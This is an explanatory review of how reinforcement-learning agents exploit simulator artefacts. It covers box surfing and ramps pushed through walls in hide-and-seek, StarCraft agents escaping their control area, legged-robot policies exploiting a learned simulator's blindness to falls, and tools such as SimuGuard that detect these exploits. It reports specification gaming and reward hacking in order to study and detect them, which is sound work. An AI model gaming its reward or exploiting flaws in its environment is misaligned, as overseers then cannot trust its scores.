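In *Learning to soar in turbulent environments*, Reddy, Celani and colleagues (2016) trained gliders in a simulated cube of air, one kilometre on each side, with a hot floor and a cold ceiling. The program computed the air's plumes and eddies from equations for fluid motion and heat, and the glider flew through them according to the usual laws of lift and drag. The team also tried a simpler model of turbulence, and the learned policy had similar features in both.

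The team used the simulation mainly to find out which cues a glider should respond to. They tried combinations of four: the speed of the rising air, its acceleration along the flight path, the difference in rising air between the two wings, and the temperature. The useful pair was acceleration and the difference between the wings, which indicate whether the lift is improving ahead of the glider or to one side. Once the glider was inside a thermal, temperature and the speed of the rising air added little.

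Two years later the group built these cues into a real glider with a wingspan of two metres (Reddy, Wong-Ng and colleagues, 2018, *Glider soaring via reinforcement learning in the field*). They trained a new policy on 15 days of flight data instead of transferring the simulated one. On 12 of those days the glider chose its turns at random. The outdoor results therefore support the choice of cues, but they don't show that the policy from the simulator would have worked.

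The new policy is a table with 45 entries. Each cue has three levels and the glider's sideways tilt has five, and the entry for each combination is to tilt 15 degrees further left, tilt 15 degrees further right, or keep the same tilt. For example, when the air rises faster under the left wing, the policy tends to tilt the glider left, where the lift is stronger. Anyone can check in the table whether the policy tracks the air, without having to infer it from videos.

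In each test flight, the glider flew to a fixed spot 250 metres above the ground, then either followed the table or turned at random for three minutes. Over five days the team compared 49 flights with the table and 37 with random turns. The median climb rate was 0.35 metres a second higher with the table, which adds up to 63 metres over three minutes. In one longer flight, the glider stayed up for about 12 minutes and reached the height of low clouds.

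This is good evidence that the strategy uses real physics, with some limits. The team excluded flights in which the air hardly moved up or down, so the figure applies to days and places with rising air. Random turning is also a weak baseline. A glider that circled steadily regardless of the cues would have been a stricter comparison, because it would separate the benefit of reacting to the air from the benefit of not turning erratically. The team did compare the full policy with one that used acceleration alone, but only in simulation.

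In Reddy and colleagues' simulations, the glider read the vertical wind directly. The real glider had to infer it from its own motion, and when its nose bobbed up and down, the readings looked like changes in the wind. The team had to model these effects and subtract them. Without such corrections, a policy trained in a simulator could fail outdoors even if the simulated air were perfectly accurate, so a failure on hardware doesn't by itself show that the strategy exploited the simulator.

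In *Revealing principles of autonomous thermal soaring in windy conditions*, Flato, Harel and colleagues (2024) used a neural network instead of a table. They trained it in simulation to keep a glider inside a thermal that drifts sideways in winds of up to 6 metres a second. The glider learned to tighten its turn whenever it flew downwind, which kept it close to the moving thermal. The researchers found that the network needed to sense the wind to succeed. They also compared its flights with recordings of wild vultures, which circle in a similar way. The vultures' flights show that the manoeuvre works in real air, but not that this network could perform it there.

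### One finger pushes and another pushes on

GalilAI describes a relay by the same kind of three-fingered robot as in the lifting experiments. After training on blocks of different sizes, the robot encountered a block with a new mass. One finger pushed the block to a second finger, which pushed it further. Sontakke and colleagues call this a "relay-kick" and explain that only light blocks complete it, so it distinguishes light blocks from heavy ones.

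The project page describes a different behaviour for the same problem. The robot touches the block lightly, with enough force to move a light block across the floor but not a heavy one, and the page doesn't mention a second finger. The two accounts may describe different runs. In the paper, the method raised no false alarms when the mass was unchanged, and it detected a change when the new mass was far enough from the one used in training. The paper doesn't report how many of those runs used a relay.

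The mechanics of a relay are ordinary, as some illustrative numbers show. A finger gives a block a short push of 0.1 newton-seconds, the friction coefficient is 0.5, and the second finger waits 8 centimetres away. The push sends a block of mass m off at a speed of 0.1/m, and friction stops it after a distance of

speed² / (2 × friction coefficient × 9.81)

A 0.1-kilogram block leaves at 1 metre a second and could slide 10 centimetres, so it reaches the second finger. A 0.2-kilogram block leaves at half that speed and stops after 2.5 centimetres. The second finger sends the light block on but misses the heavy one, which turns a difference of a few centimetres into a much larger one. The separation score rewards all-or-nothing results like this.

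None of this requires a simulator artefact, as long as the contact solver models the push and friction roughly correctly. The word "relay" is a separate problem because it suggests that the first finger sends the block to the second on purpose.

### Moving the receiver

A relay can be a planned hand-over, in which the first limb releases the object where the receiver can easily take it, or a chain of separate pushes, in which each limb pushes whatever comes within reach or repeats a stored movement, and the object happens to travel from one to the next. If the receiver was always in the same place during training, the two will look identical on video.

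Researchers can separate them by moving only the limb that is supposed to receive the object, while keeping the trained policy fixed and starting the object from the same spot each time. If the policy also controls that limb, they have to hold it in its new place. They then record where the object is when the first limb loses contact with it, and repeat each condition often enough to know how much this point varies by chance. The following numbers are invented, and all distances are measured from the object's starting point.

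| Receiver's position | Release point in a planned hand-over | Release point in a chain of pushes |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cm, as in training | 22 cm | 22 cm |
| 35 cm | 26 cm | 22 cm |
| 40 cm | 30 cm | 22 cm |
| Removed | The limb keeps hold of the object | 22 cm |

In the hand-over, the release point moves 0.8 centimetres for every centimetre the receiver moves, while in the chain it stays put. If the release point normally varies by about a centimetre, the 8-centimetre shift from moving the receiver 10 centimetres is easy to see. When the first limb throws or kicks the object instead of carrying it, the speed and direction at release also matter, because a policy could aim at the new position without letting go any later.

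To learn anything from an unchanged release point, researchers should move the receiver far enough that the usual release fails. A receiver with a long reach could still collect the object from the usual place after moving 10 centimetres, so even a policy that plans its hand-overs could succeed without changing its release point.

A changed release point can also mislead, because a neural network that receives unfamiliar joint readings may behave erratically and drop the object somewhere new. The change counts as evidence of a planned hand-over if it goes in the right direction, grows with the distance, and still lets the receiver take the object. Removing the receiver is harder to interpret, because a policy trained only with a receiver present may break down without one.

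The relay-kick's result can be predicted without running the test, because the first finger's commands don't change and it will make the same push wherever the second finger is. Any coordination came from the search, which kept a sequence that put the second finger in the right place at the right time. If researchers moved the second finger and then repeated the search, the new sequence might well send the block to the new position. The relay would then appear to pass the test, but only because the search had found another fixed sequence.

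## How do simulators create false effects, and how have policies exploited them?

The relay relies only on physics that also exists in the real world, and the sail mostly does too. Other strategies work only because of an error in the simulator. Engineers can often trace the error to one part of the computation, such as the time step, the handling of overlapping bodies, the friction law or the motor model.

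### Energy from coarse time steps

A mass on a spring can show how a time step creates energy. Suppose a 1-kilogram mass on a spring with a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre is pulled out 10 centimetres and released. Without friction, a real mass would move back and forth forever, and its kinetic energy plus the energy in the spring would always total 0.5 joules.

The simplest way to compute this motion is *explicit Euler integration*, which works out the new position and the new speed from the old values of both:

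new x = x + h·v

new v = v − h·(k/m)·x

Here x is the position, v the speed, h the time step, k the stiffness and m the mass. With a step of 0.01 seconds, the motion begins like this:

| Time | Position | Speed | Total energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 10 cm | 0 m/s | 0.500 J |
| 0.01 s | 10 cm | −0.1 m/s | 0.505 J |
| 0.02 s | 9.9 cm | −0.2 m/s | 0.510 J |

In the first step, the mass gains speed before the spring has shortened, so it gains kinetic energy without the spring losing any. Each step multiplies the total energy by 1 + h²k/m, which is 1.01 here. After one second, the total energy is 2.7 times its starting value. A step of 0.001 seconds would limit the gain over that second to about 10%, while a step of 0.05 seconds would multiply the energy by 87.

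Brax removes most of the problem by moving the bodies before it computes the forces. For this spring and a step of 0.01 seconds, the energy then stays within about 5% of the true value. But this method also fails when the spring is too stiff for the step. With a step of 0.05 seconds and a 1-kilogram mass, the stiffness limit is 1,600 newtons per metre. A spring at that limit isn't especially stiff, since it compresses by 6 millimetres when the mass rests on it.

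Simulated robots contain many such springs. A motor that holds a joint at a set angle behaves like a spring, and many physics engines model the contact between two surfaces as a spring too. A policy that makes a stiff joint tremble could therefore gain energy that the reward's penalty for motor effort doesn't count.

Rounding can produce false motion too. Many simulators store numbers with about seven significant digits, so a position 900 metres from the origin can change only in jumps of about 0.06 millimetres. If the simulator updates positions every 0.001 seconds, a body that should move at 5 centimetres a second would move at 6, and one that should move at 3 would not move at all. The error rarely matters near the origin, where the jumps are far smaller.

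Karl Sims warned about both kinds of error in 1994, when he evolved simulated creatures built from blocks. His program varied their bodies and controllers together and kept the ones that swam, walked or jumped best. He expected evolution to find any bug that let energy leak into the simulation, and to find even rounding errors.

*Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* (Taylor and Massey, 2001) describes a rebuild of Sims's system around a commercial physics engine, using time steps of 0.05 seconds. Although Taylor and Massey limited the forces at the joints, some creatures still evolved movements too violent for the engine to compute at that step size. Errors built up until the engine could no longer find a solution and the creature's parts flew off in random directions, which they called exploding. They had to monitor each creature and stop the run if the engine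 issued too many warnings or speeds became implausible.

They don't report whether exploding ever raised a creature's score. It could have, because in most runs the score depended on how far the creature's centre of mass had moved, and a burst of false velocity might have counted as fast swimming. They did see specification gaming that involved no engine fault. Some other creatures started out folded up and then unfolded in one direction, as a real animal could, which shifted the centre of mass without sustained swimming.

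### Bodies that overlap

When a fast-moving hand ends up inside a block after a time step, a physics engine that models contact as a spring pushes the two apart with a force proportional to the overlap. A real hand would have had to do work to press that far into the block, but the simulated hand may have skipped most of that work by jumping straight to the overlapping position.

Suppose the contact has a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre and the overlap is 1 centimetre. The contact stores ½ × 10,000 × 0.01² = 0.5 joules. If all of this energy goes into a 100-gram block, the block leaves at just over 3 metres a second and rises about half a metre.

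Other engines correct an overlap by giving the bodies a speed that would separate them within a set time. The block needs a speed of 1.2 metres a second to clear a 1-centimetre overlap in one step of 1/120 of a second. If the engine treats this correction as ordinary velocity, the block keeps moving after the overlap is gone. Engineers therefore cap the separation speed, but the cap of 10 metres a second in the humanoid study described earlier would still let a body fly 5 metres into the air.

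An engine may also push a body out on the wrong side. When two bodies overlap, the engine usually separates them along the shortest path. Once an object is more than halfway through a thin wall, that path leads out the far side, so a policy that can force an object past the middle can get it through the wall.

### Creeping and hovering

Real friction holds a block still on a gentle slope unless the pull on it exceeds a limit. This is hard to compute because the friction on a resting block can take any value up to that limit. Many engines use a smoother rule that makes friction proportional to sliding speed at low speeds. Under this rule there is no friction on a block at rest, so the block has to slide a little before friction resists it.

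On a 10-degree slope, gravity pulls a 1-kilogram block downhill with a force of 1.7 newtons. If the physics engine supplies 170 newtons of friction for each metre per second of sliding speed, the block settles at 1 centimetre per second and creeps 15 centimetres in a 15-second episode. A foot that should grip the floor would creep in the same way when the robot leans on it, and the creep would add to a reward for forward speed.

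Another simplification makes the equations easier to solve but forces sliding bodies to lift slightly. A body that slides steadily then travels above the floor at a height of about

friction coefficient × sliding speed × time step

With a friction coefficient of 0.5, a sliding speed of 1 metre a second and a time step of 1/120 of a second, the gap between the body and the floor is about 4 millimetres. The floor supports the body's weight and slows it down without touching it. Some engines also let users set a distance at which two bodies start pushing on each other before they touch, which softens impacts.

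It is easier to show mathematically that creeping and hovering can occur than to find them in a trained policy, but the hip-sliding humanoid would be a good case to check for both.

### Six strategies in a game of hide-and-seek

The best-known exploits of a physics engine come from *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), in which the researchers also saw the strategies they had hoped for. They trained two teams, each with one to three simple round agents, to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo. The playing area contained walls, two movable ramps and three to nine movable boxes. An agent could push itself in any horizontal direction, turn, grab a nearby object, and lock an object so that the other team could not move it.

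The hiders earned 1 point at every step in which no seeker saw any of them, and lost 1 point otherwise. The seekers' reward was the reverse. An episode lasted 240 steps, and the seekers could not move for the first 40% of them. The reward did not mention boxes or ramps. As each team got better, it gave the other a new problem to solve, and the strategies appeared in this order:

| Team | Strategy | Episodes of training, roughly |
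|---|---|---|
| Both | Running away and chasing | From the start |
| Hiders | Building a fort from boxes and locking them | 25 million |
| Seekers | Moving a ramp to the fort and jumping in | 100 million |
| Hiders | Taking the ramps to the edge and locking them there | 110 million |
| Seekers | Riding a box to the fort, or *box surfing* | 380 million |
| Hiders | Locking all the boxes before building the fort | Later still |

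Baker and colleagues expected the sequence to end when the hiders locked the ramps away. OpenAI, where most of the team worked, says on its website that the researchers had not known their environment allowed some of the strategies.

The progression appeared in the three independent training runs that the team plots, but it depended on variety in the environment. All six strategies appeared when the walls and starting positions varied at random. Without walls, and with only one agent on each side, the progression stopped at the second strategy, with hiders running away behind boxes that they carried as shields.

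### How the seekers surfed

To surf, a seeker dragged a box to one of the locked ramps, walked up the ramp and stepped onto the box. It then grabbed the box and pushed itself forward, which moved the box too. It rode the box to the fort and jumped in.

Baker and colleagues explain that an agent's movement command applies a force directly to its body, whether or not the agent is on the ground. A real walker or wheeled robot moves by pushing backwards on whatever it stands on. If it stands on a box, the box receives an equal and opposite push, and the two pushes cancel for the pair. In the simulation, nothing receives the opposite push, so the force on the agent isn't cancelled.

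In an example with invented numbers, the agent weighs 50 kilograms, the box weighs 30, the friction coefficient between box and floor is 0.2, and the movement force is 200 newtons. Friction can resist with up to 157 newtons, so the remaining 43 newtons accelerate the agent and box together at about half a metre per second squared. A person standing on a real box could at best move it in jerks, by throwing their weight forward quickly and drawing it back slowly.

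Surfing, which Dharna and colleagues describe as a bug in the physics simulator, is more precisely a fault in the model of the agent. The designers chose to move the agents with an outside force, and MuJoCo correctly computed how a body moves when pushed that way. Shortening the time step would therefore not stop the surfing, and another engine with the same kind of agent would probably reproduce it.

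Whether surfing is an artefact also depends on what the agent is supposed to represent. A small hovercraft could surf on a real box, because its propeller pushes against the air. Baker and colleagues count surfing among the ways their agents exploited inaccuracies in the environment, which makes sense if the agents represent people or ground robots.

### How the hiders lost a ramp on purpose

The hiders also found that they could keep a ramp from the seekers by pushing it into a corner of the playing area at just the right angle, which sent it through the wall. In a passage that Dharna and colleagues quote, the team attributes this to the hiders' abuse of MuJoCo's contact physics but does not say which computation failed. The most likely cause is a deep overlap between the ramp and the walls. In a corner, the solver has to keep the ramp out of two walls while the agents keep pushing, and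 if it lets the ramp sink far enough, the shortest way out of the overlap may lead outside the playing area.

The seekers also learned to launch themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle, according to Packt Hub, a technology news site. This is consistent with the engine forcing apart a ramp, a wall and an agent that overlap, but the site's description is too short to confirm it.

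Pushing a ramp through the wall serves the same purpose as locking it at the edge and earns the same reward. It counts as an exploit only because walls are supposed to be solid, whereas the game's rules allow agents to lock objects in place.

Two other surprises in the study needed no false physics. In early versions the floor had no edge, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran backwards with it forever. A strong enough robot could do the same on an endless plain. The team stopped this by adding outer walls and a penalty for leaving the area. In a variant where the hiders had to protect food, Baker and colleagues expected them to build a large fort around it. Instead, the hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner during the preparation phase and walled them in with boxes. The researchers call this completely surprising, but it required only ordinary pushing and blocking.

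### Why one strategy counts as tool use and the other as an exploit

Baker and colleagues describe building forts and using ramps as tool use. They say the agents intentionally change their environment, and contrast this with earlier work that rewarded agents directly for handling tools. Besides watching episodes, they measured how far objects moved and how many the agents locked. Ramps moved more during the chase when the seekers began to use them, and the agents locked more boxes when the hiders began to build forts. These measurements show that the agents handled the objects more, but they do not show that the agents did so intentionally.

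By the same standard, box surfing is tool use. It takes more steps than climbing a ramp, and the seekers needed almost four times as many episodes to learn it. Boxes moved slightly more during the chase when it appeared. If a seeker deserves credit for moving a ramp to a wall and climbing it, it also deserves credit for bringing a box to a ramp, getting on the box and steering it to the fort. Surfing gets a different label because people know that real ramps help a climber over a wall and that nobody can ride a box by pushing on themselves. That label reflects a judgement about the simulator and shouldn't affect how much skill one sees in the agent.

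The seekers' use of ramps may also have relied partly on unrealistic physics. Agents could push themselves without touching the ground, so a seeker may have kept accelerating over the wall after leaving the ramp. It could also have climbed a ramp too slippery for a wheeled robot. Baker and colleagues don't report how the seekers would have done if the force had worked only on the ground. They could probably still have used gentle ramps, but some of the jumps might have fallen short. Later tests of whether the agents' skills carried over to other tasks gave mixed results.

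### What collections of anecdotes can show

Stories like these used to circulate mostly by word of mouth. In 2018, Lehman and colleagues collected those from artificial life and evolutionary computation, the fields Sims had worked in, in *The surprising creativity of digital evolution*. Dharna and colleagues present *AI Finds A Way* as the sequel, which extends the search to the rest of machine learning. The researchers involved contributed 16 of its 26 stories, and the others come from papers and interviews. The collection focuses on surprises that came up during other work and mostly leaves out tests staged to see whether an AI will misbehave.

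First-hand accounts are useful because published papers often leave out failed versions of an environment. But the editors chose stories because they were surprising, so the collections can't show how often training ends in an exploit. Some accounts also describe the surprising behavior much better than they explain its cause, as with the humanoid on its hips.

Dharna and colleagues sort their cases of reward hacking, another name for specification gaming, by whether the reward or the environment was at fault, though they admit the distinction is fuzzy. In one case, agents trained to fight battles in the video game StarCraft II learned to run out of the area in which the training program controlled them. The game's own, fairly competent computer player then took over and fought for them. Dharna and colleagues class this as an environment fault because the researchers changed the area's boundary,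 but they would have classed it as a reward fault if the researchers had added a penalty instead.

A strategy can depend on an accident of the training environment even without a simulator. Bird and Layzell used artificial evolution to configure a real electronic circuit that was supposed to produce a steady signal at 25,000 cycles a second. They deliberately left out the capacitors that normally set such a rhythm. The best circuits scored well by acting as radio receivers. Their circuit-board tracks worked as an antenna, and they amplified nearby computers' signals, which looked steady over the 2 milliseconds in which the researchers measured them. The strategy used only real physics, but the circuit would presumably have failed in a room without those computers.

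### Exploits in learned simulators

A learned simulator's false effects come from errors in its predictions rather than from a contact solver. Its predictions are unreliable in situations where it had little training data, and a small error can grow because each prediction becomes the input for the next.

Ha and Schmidhuber's agent, which kept fireballs from forming in its learned version of Doom, trained in a simulator made of two networks. One compressed each picture of the game into a short code, and the other predicted the next code. A very small controller then learned to play using only these predictions. In the passage that Dharna and colleagues quote, Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons why the agent could exploit the simulator. The controller received the predicting network's internal state, which they compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. The controller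 could also steer the simulated game into situations unlike the training data, where the predictions were wrong.

Singh made a more detailed diagnosis by auditing a learned simulator for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot with 12 motorised joints. The simulator predicts the robot's next state from its last 32 states and the commands to its joints. The policy trains on runs of 100 predicted steps, or 2 seconds, which Singh calls imagination.

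Singh first measured how errors grow. He trained some versions of the simulator to predict a single step and others to predict eight steps in a row from their own output. Compared with the eight-step versions, the single-step versions had 14% less error after one step but 2.6 times as much after 100 steps. Singh traced the difference to small errors, which grew in the single-step versions but died out in the eight-step versions.

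Singh then trained policies inside three simulators he had built from 200 seconds of published walking data. In episodes generated by the learned simulators, these policies scored between 3.79 and 5.13, compared with 2.07 for a policy trained in the simulator the original team had released. At most 0.2% of 512 such episodes ended in a fall. When Singh ran the same policies in MuJoCo, they fell in all 80 episodes. Walking was possible in his MuJoCo model, since the original team's own policy fell in only 1 of 80 episodes there.

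### Why the robot never fell in imagination

In the 200 seconds of data, the robot trots on flat ground and never falls, so the part of the simulator that predicts falls had no examples to learn from. When Singh gave his simulators real sequences that led up to a fall, they predicted it within 0.2 seconds in at most 12% of cases. The released simulator also missed all eight falls he tested from its own policy.

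Without falls, training did not discourage dangerous movements. The failed policies moved into states and commands 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than the original team's policy did. Training also included commands to walk at many speeds and turning rates, only 12.8% of which were close to any in the recording. The simulator was accurate on recorded walking, but the failed policies mostly operated outside that range.

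This counts as an exploit because the high score depended on the simulator's failure to predict falls. The policy only had to drift into movements whose risk of falling the simulator underestimated, whereas box surfing required a clever manoeuvre.

A common remedy is to train several predictors and subtract their disagreement from the reward, so that the policy stays in states where their predictions agree. Singh tried this with five predictors trained on the same data. One of the resulting policies stood still, and another fell in every MuJoCo episode. For the policy that fell, the simulator now erred in the other direction, predicting a fall by about the 17th step of every imagined episode.

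Singh also generated 6 million steps of new data in MuJoCo, including noisy and random movements. A policy trained in the resulting simulator learned to end its imagined episodes as soon as possible, because the penalty for disagreement outweighed any reward it could get by walking. The episodes shrank from 228 steps to 1. This is closer to specification gaming than to an exploit. It also doesn't prove that more data can't help, because Singh found that he had scaled the robot's measurements badly and had trained the simulator on only about a tenth of the data.

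To detect when a simulator becomes unreliable during a run, Singh tested whether the predicted joint angles changed as the predicted joint speeds implied. This check did no better than chance. A simulator's predictions can be consistent with each other and still be wrong, for example when they show a robot moving smoothly and staying upright although a real one would have toppled.

A more informative test was to take a policy already known to walk and run it in the simulator. This walk test was far better than the simulators' error eight steps ahead at ranking the released simulator and 18 altered copies by how well they trained new policies. Singh warns that the test may only measure how much each copy differed from the original. The test also needs a working policy, which a team with a new robot may not have.

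### Training a simulator against its exploits

The usual way to train a learned simulator is to reduce its average error on recorded data, while a policy's training searches for the places where the error is largest and most profitable. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* proposes to train the simulator against that search. It treats the problem as a game in which one player chooses a policy to make the simulator look as wrong as possible, and the other adjusts the simulator in response. The aim is

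min over simulators M̂ of max over policies π of | V(π, M) − V(π, M̂) |

where M is the real environment, and V is a policy's expected total reward.

An invented example shows how this criterion differs from ordinary accuracy. Simulator A overstates every policy's score by 5 points. Simulator B is exact for 999 policies out of 1,000 but overstates the other one's score by 200 points. B's average error is far lower, at 0.2 points compared with 5, but a search for the highest score may well pick the one policy that B gets wrong. A is better by the new criterion because its worst error is 5 points, compared with 200 for B. A would also rank the policies correctly, since it adds the same amount to every score.

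Nobody can try every policy, so the method uses a *critic*, a function that scores the simulator's error in a single step. The paper proves that searching for the worst policy is then equivalent to ordinary training with this error as the reward. The method therefore trains a policy to maximize the simulator's error, collects real data where that policy goes, and corrects the simulator there.

For Singh's robot, such a policy would probably head for the falls missing from the recording. Someone would then have to record those falls, which is easy in a physics engine but hard on a real machine weighing more than 50 kilograms. The paper reports that its method cut prediction error in the regions that matter by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2, and that policies trained in the simulator came close to the best possible performance in the true environment. The experiments use a controlled two-dimensional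 scenario, which is much simpler than a legged robot making and breaking contact with the ground.

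## How can one test whether a strategy depends on a simulator artefact?

A strategy that depends on an artefact should stop working when the artefact is removed. Researchers can check this without a physical robot by changing the simulator and running the strategy again. They can also search the recorded motion for energy or momentum that has no source. Each of these tests misses some kinds of artefact.

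### Smaller time steps and other solver settings

Halving the time step is the easiest test. For the mass on a spring, it cuts the false energy gained in one second from 170% of the starting energy to about 65%. A strategy that depends on such errors should also become less effective. The simulator has to take twice as many steps between motor commands, because otherwise the test also changes how often the policy can react.

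In 2015, Erez, Tassa and Todorov compared MuJoCo, which they develop, with four other physics engines in *Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics*. In one test, a simulated hand closed around a capsule while the arm swung about. In all four engines that could run this test, the hand held the capsule if the time step was short enough. The longest step that worked was 16 milliseconds in MuJoCo, 2 in PhysX, 1/4 in ODE and 1/32 in Bullet. These engines have changed since, but the test shows that a coarse time step can also make a sound grasp fail.

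Comparing two whole runs can be misleading because tiny differences grow quickly when a robot tumbles, even if both simulations are accurate. Erez and colleagues therefore computed a reference run with a very short time step, restarted the coarser simulation from points along it, and measured how far it deviated from the reference over short stretches. For a learned strategy, comparing success rates over many episodes is easier.

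A shorter time step doesn't correct faults in the model, such as the outside force in box surfing or the full wind on sheltered panels. In *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021) found that shortening the step below 1/1480 of a second didn't bring any of three engines closer to recordings of a real tossed cube. A shorter step can even strengthen an artefact. An engine that removes a 2-centimetre overlap in a single step pushes the bodies apart at 5 metres a second with a 4-millisecond step, and at 10 metres a second with a 2-millisecond step.

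Changing other settings can help narrow down the cause. If a strategy fails once the researcher caps the speed at which the engine separates overlapping bodies, it probably relied on an overlap. If it fails when the solver makes more passes over the contacts, it may have relied on forces that the solver had not finished computing.

### Checking energy and momentum

Robots don't conserve energy, since motors add it and friction removes it. *Physics-Informed Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) therefore compares the change in a simulated system's total energy with the work done by its motors, and treats any difference as an error. When friction and impacts also turn energy into heat, the rule becomes

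change in energy ≤ work done by the motors

where energy includes motion, height and anything stored in springs.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, describe a case that clearly breaks this rule. A simulated robot places a 10-gram can in a basket and lets go. Within one step of 4 milliseconds, the can's speed jumps from 0.2 to 22 metres a second, although no part of the robot is touching it. Its energy of motion is

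- before the jump: ½ × 0.01 × 0.2² = 0.0002 joules
- after the jump: ½ × 0.01 × 22² = 2.42 joules

The motors did no work on the can, and a fall of 20 centimetres would have supplied only 0.02 joules. The contact solver must have created nearly all the remaining energy. This added energy would be easy to miss over a whole episode, because the motors may do hundreds of joules of work and friction may remove most of it. The check therefore has to cover the moment when the strategy succeeds or fails.

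A momentum check might miss the flying can. The can gained about 0.22 newton-seconds of momentum, and if the solver pushed the 0.5-kilogram basket back equally hard, the basket moved off at 0.44 metres a second and the total momentum stayed the same.

An energy check can miss the artefact in box surfing. If the researcher counts the seeker's movement force as a motor, the work done by that force accounts for all the energy gained. A momentum check would still show that nothing receives the opposite push.

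Some artefacts pass both checks. A block that creeps down a slope loses height and turns the energy into heat, as a real sliding block would. A simulator with the wrong masses can also conserve its own energy perfectly. *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (2026) derives a conserved energy from a simulated system's motion. When the second link of a two-link pendulum is 10% too heavy, the faulty model's energy in the upright position is 21.07 instead of 19.60, but only someone who knows the correct mass would notice. The method can't recover the energy at the task's standard time step of 0.2 seconds, which is too coarse.

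### How SimuGuard finds suspicious contacts

Zhou and colleagues found the flying can with SimuGuard, a program that attaches to robot benchmarks (standard sets of simulated tasks). Most of their tests used RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark that runs on PhysX. They mainly examined LingBot-VA and HyVLA, two policies that work from camera images.

Before every engine step, SimuGuard records the targets and forces sent to the motors, and any change the benchmark's own code makes to the scene. After the step, it records the position and velocity of every body and the force and depth of every contact. Video would miss the false push, which lasts one step and falls between two camera frames. In a check on 59 objects, the paths were identical with SimuGuard on and off, so the recording doesn't disturb the simulation.

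The program then looks for objects that start moving too fast after a contact:

1. **Sudden motion.** It picks out an object that touched something in the last 40 milliseconds, is moving faster than 0.5 metres a second, and changed its velocity by at least 0.35 metres a second in one step. Within 240 milliseconds the object must also travel 4 centimetres, and either fly free or keep colliding violently with its container.
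2. **Gravity.** It discards the event unless the object moves more than 1.5 times as fast as a fall from the same height would explain. The can would have needed a fall of about 25 metres to reach 22 metres a second.
3. **Motion passed on by the robot.** A robot that shoves a basket also moves the bread inside it. SimuGuard therefore finds any body that was touching both the robot and the object, and discards the event if the object moves less than 1.5 times as fast as that body did.

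On a task where the robot drops bottles into a bin, the gravity check correctly removed all 20 events that the motion check had flagged.

Five robotics engineers reviewed 40 clips of events flagged in the can task and judged 37 of them physically implausible. On two other benchmarks, RoboLab and RoboDojo, only 26% and 30% of the flags were real artefacts, so a person still has to check them. SimuGuard checks only for violent throws. It would miss a foot that slowly creeps along the floor, or box surfing, which adds about 2 millimetres per second at each step in the earlier example. Zhou and colleagues had to write a separate rule to find objects that stuck to an open gripper.

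### Replaying an episode with one setting changed

An artefact can appear in an episode without causing the outcome. *Counterfactual replay* tests whether the artefact caused the outcome by running the recorded episode again with the same motor commands and one simulator setting changed.

The replay first has to be exact, because otherwise a small mismatch might change the outcome. SimuGuard rebuilds the scene from its original random seed and applies the recorded commands from the first step. It can't start partway through, because PhysX doesn't restore a saved state exactly once bodies are touching. Even copying the motion perfectly isn't always enough, because RoboTwin's success check also uses how far the robot was told to open its gripper. Without that value, the replay reproduced only 7 of 12 outcomes in one task.

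Zhou and colleagues changed the setting 0.1 seconds before the artefact, so that everything earlier stayed identical. When they changed a setting from the start, even failures without an artefact turned into successes, so they couldn't tell what the artefact had contributed. The following results are for the can task, where 21 of LingBot-VA's failures contained an artefact.

| Setting changed | Failures that became successes | Can's typical top speed |
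|---|---|---|
| Separation speed capped at 1 m/s | 18 of 21 | 1.4 m/s |
| Can made ten times heavier | 14 of 21 | 3.7 m/s |
| More passes by the contact solver | 12 of 21 | 11.2 m/s |

More solver passes turned over half of the failed episodes into successes, but the can still flew off at 11 metres a second. Almost any change to the simulation alters where a thrown can lands, and sometimes it lands in the basket, so a changed outcome is weak evidence about the cause unless the motion changes too. The result with the cap is stronger evidence because the cap also slowed the can. As a control, the team briefly applied a cap to the handled object in 133 episodes without an artefact, and no outcome changed.

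### The overlap that did not exist

At the moment of a throw, PhysX typically reported that the can was 21.5 millimetres inside the basket's wall. But in the 35 episodes that Zhou and colleagues traced, the two pieces were typically 15 millimetres apart. The can moved less than a millimetre in that step, so it could not have entered the wall.

The error comes from the way PhysX measures distance. It represents the can and the basket as collections of simple pieces, and searches for the closest points of two pieces by building triangles from their corners. Version 5.3.1, which RoboTwin uses, rejects a triangle as too thin when

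|ab × ac|² ≤ 2⁻²³

where ab and ac are two sides in metres, and |ab × ac| is twice the triangle's area. The limit is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, whatever the size of the objects. A right-angled triangle with two sides of 1.8 centimetres gives 1.05 × 10⁻⁷, so PhysX rejects it although its shape is perfectly good. The small pieces of a thin basket wall produce many such triangles.

After the rejection, the search stops early and returns the wrong points. PhysX may then measure from the far side of a piece and report the gap plus the piece's thickness as an overlap. The solver removes this overlap in one step. Clearing 21.5 millimetres in 4 milliseconds requires a speed of 5.4 metres a second, and the can's speed typically jumped by about that much. The jump to 22 metres a second was an extreme case.

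A later version of PhysX lowers the limit to 2⁻⁴⁶, so it rejects the same kind of triangle only when its sides are shorter than about 0.35 millimetres. Zhou and colleagues ran PhysX's contact code outside the simulator on 20 false contacts from the can task and a bowl-stacking task. The code reproduced all 20 with the old limit and none with the new one, while four real overlaps kept their depth. This is strong evidence that the old limit caused the false contacts, because the researchers changed nothing else.

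The repair doesn't make PhysX correct in general. In a separate test, a heavy cube landed on a light one, and the light cube shot away at 63 metres a second under either limit because the engine removed a real overlap between them too fast.

### Failures and successes that the policy did not earn

Most of the artefacts occurred in five tasks that involve placing or stacking objects in thin-walled containers. Artefacts occurred in 40 of LingBot-VA's 44 failures on these tasks. After the repair, it succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes, compared with 89 before, and no episode contained an artefact. Its results on 39 other tasks hardly changed, with 721 successes out of 780 before the repair and 719 after.

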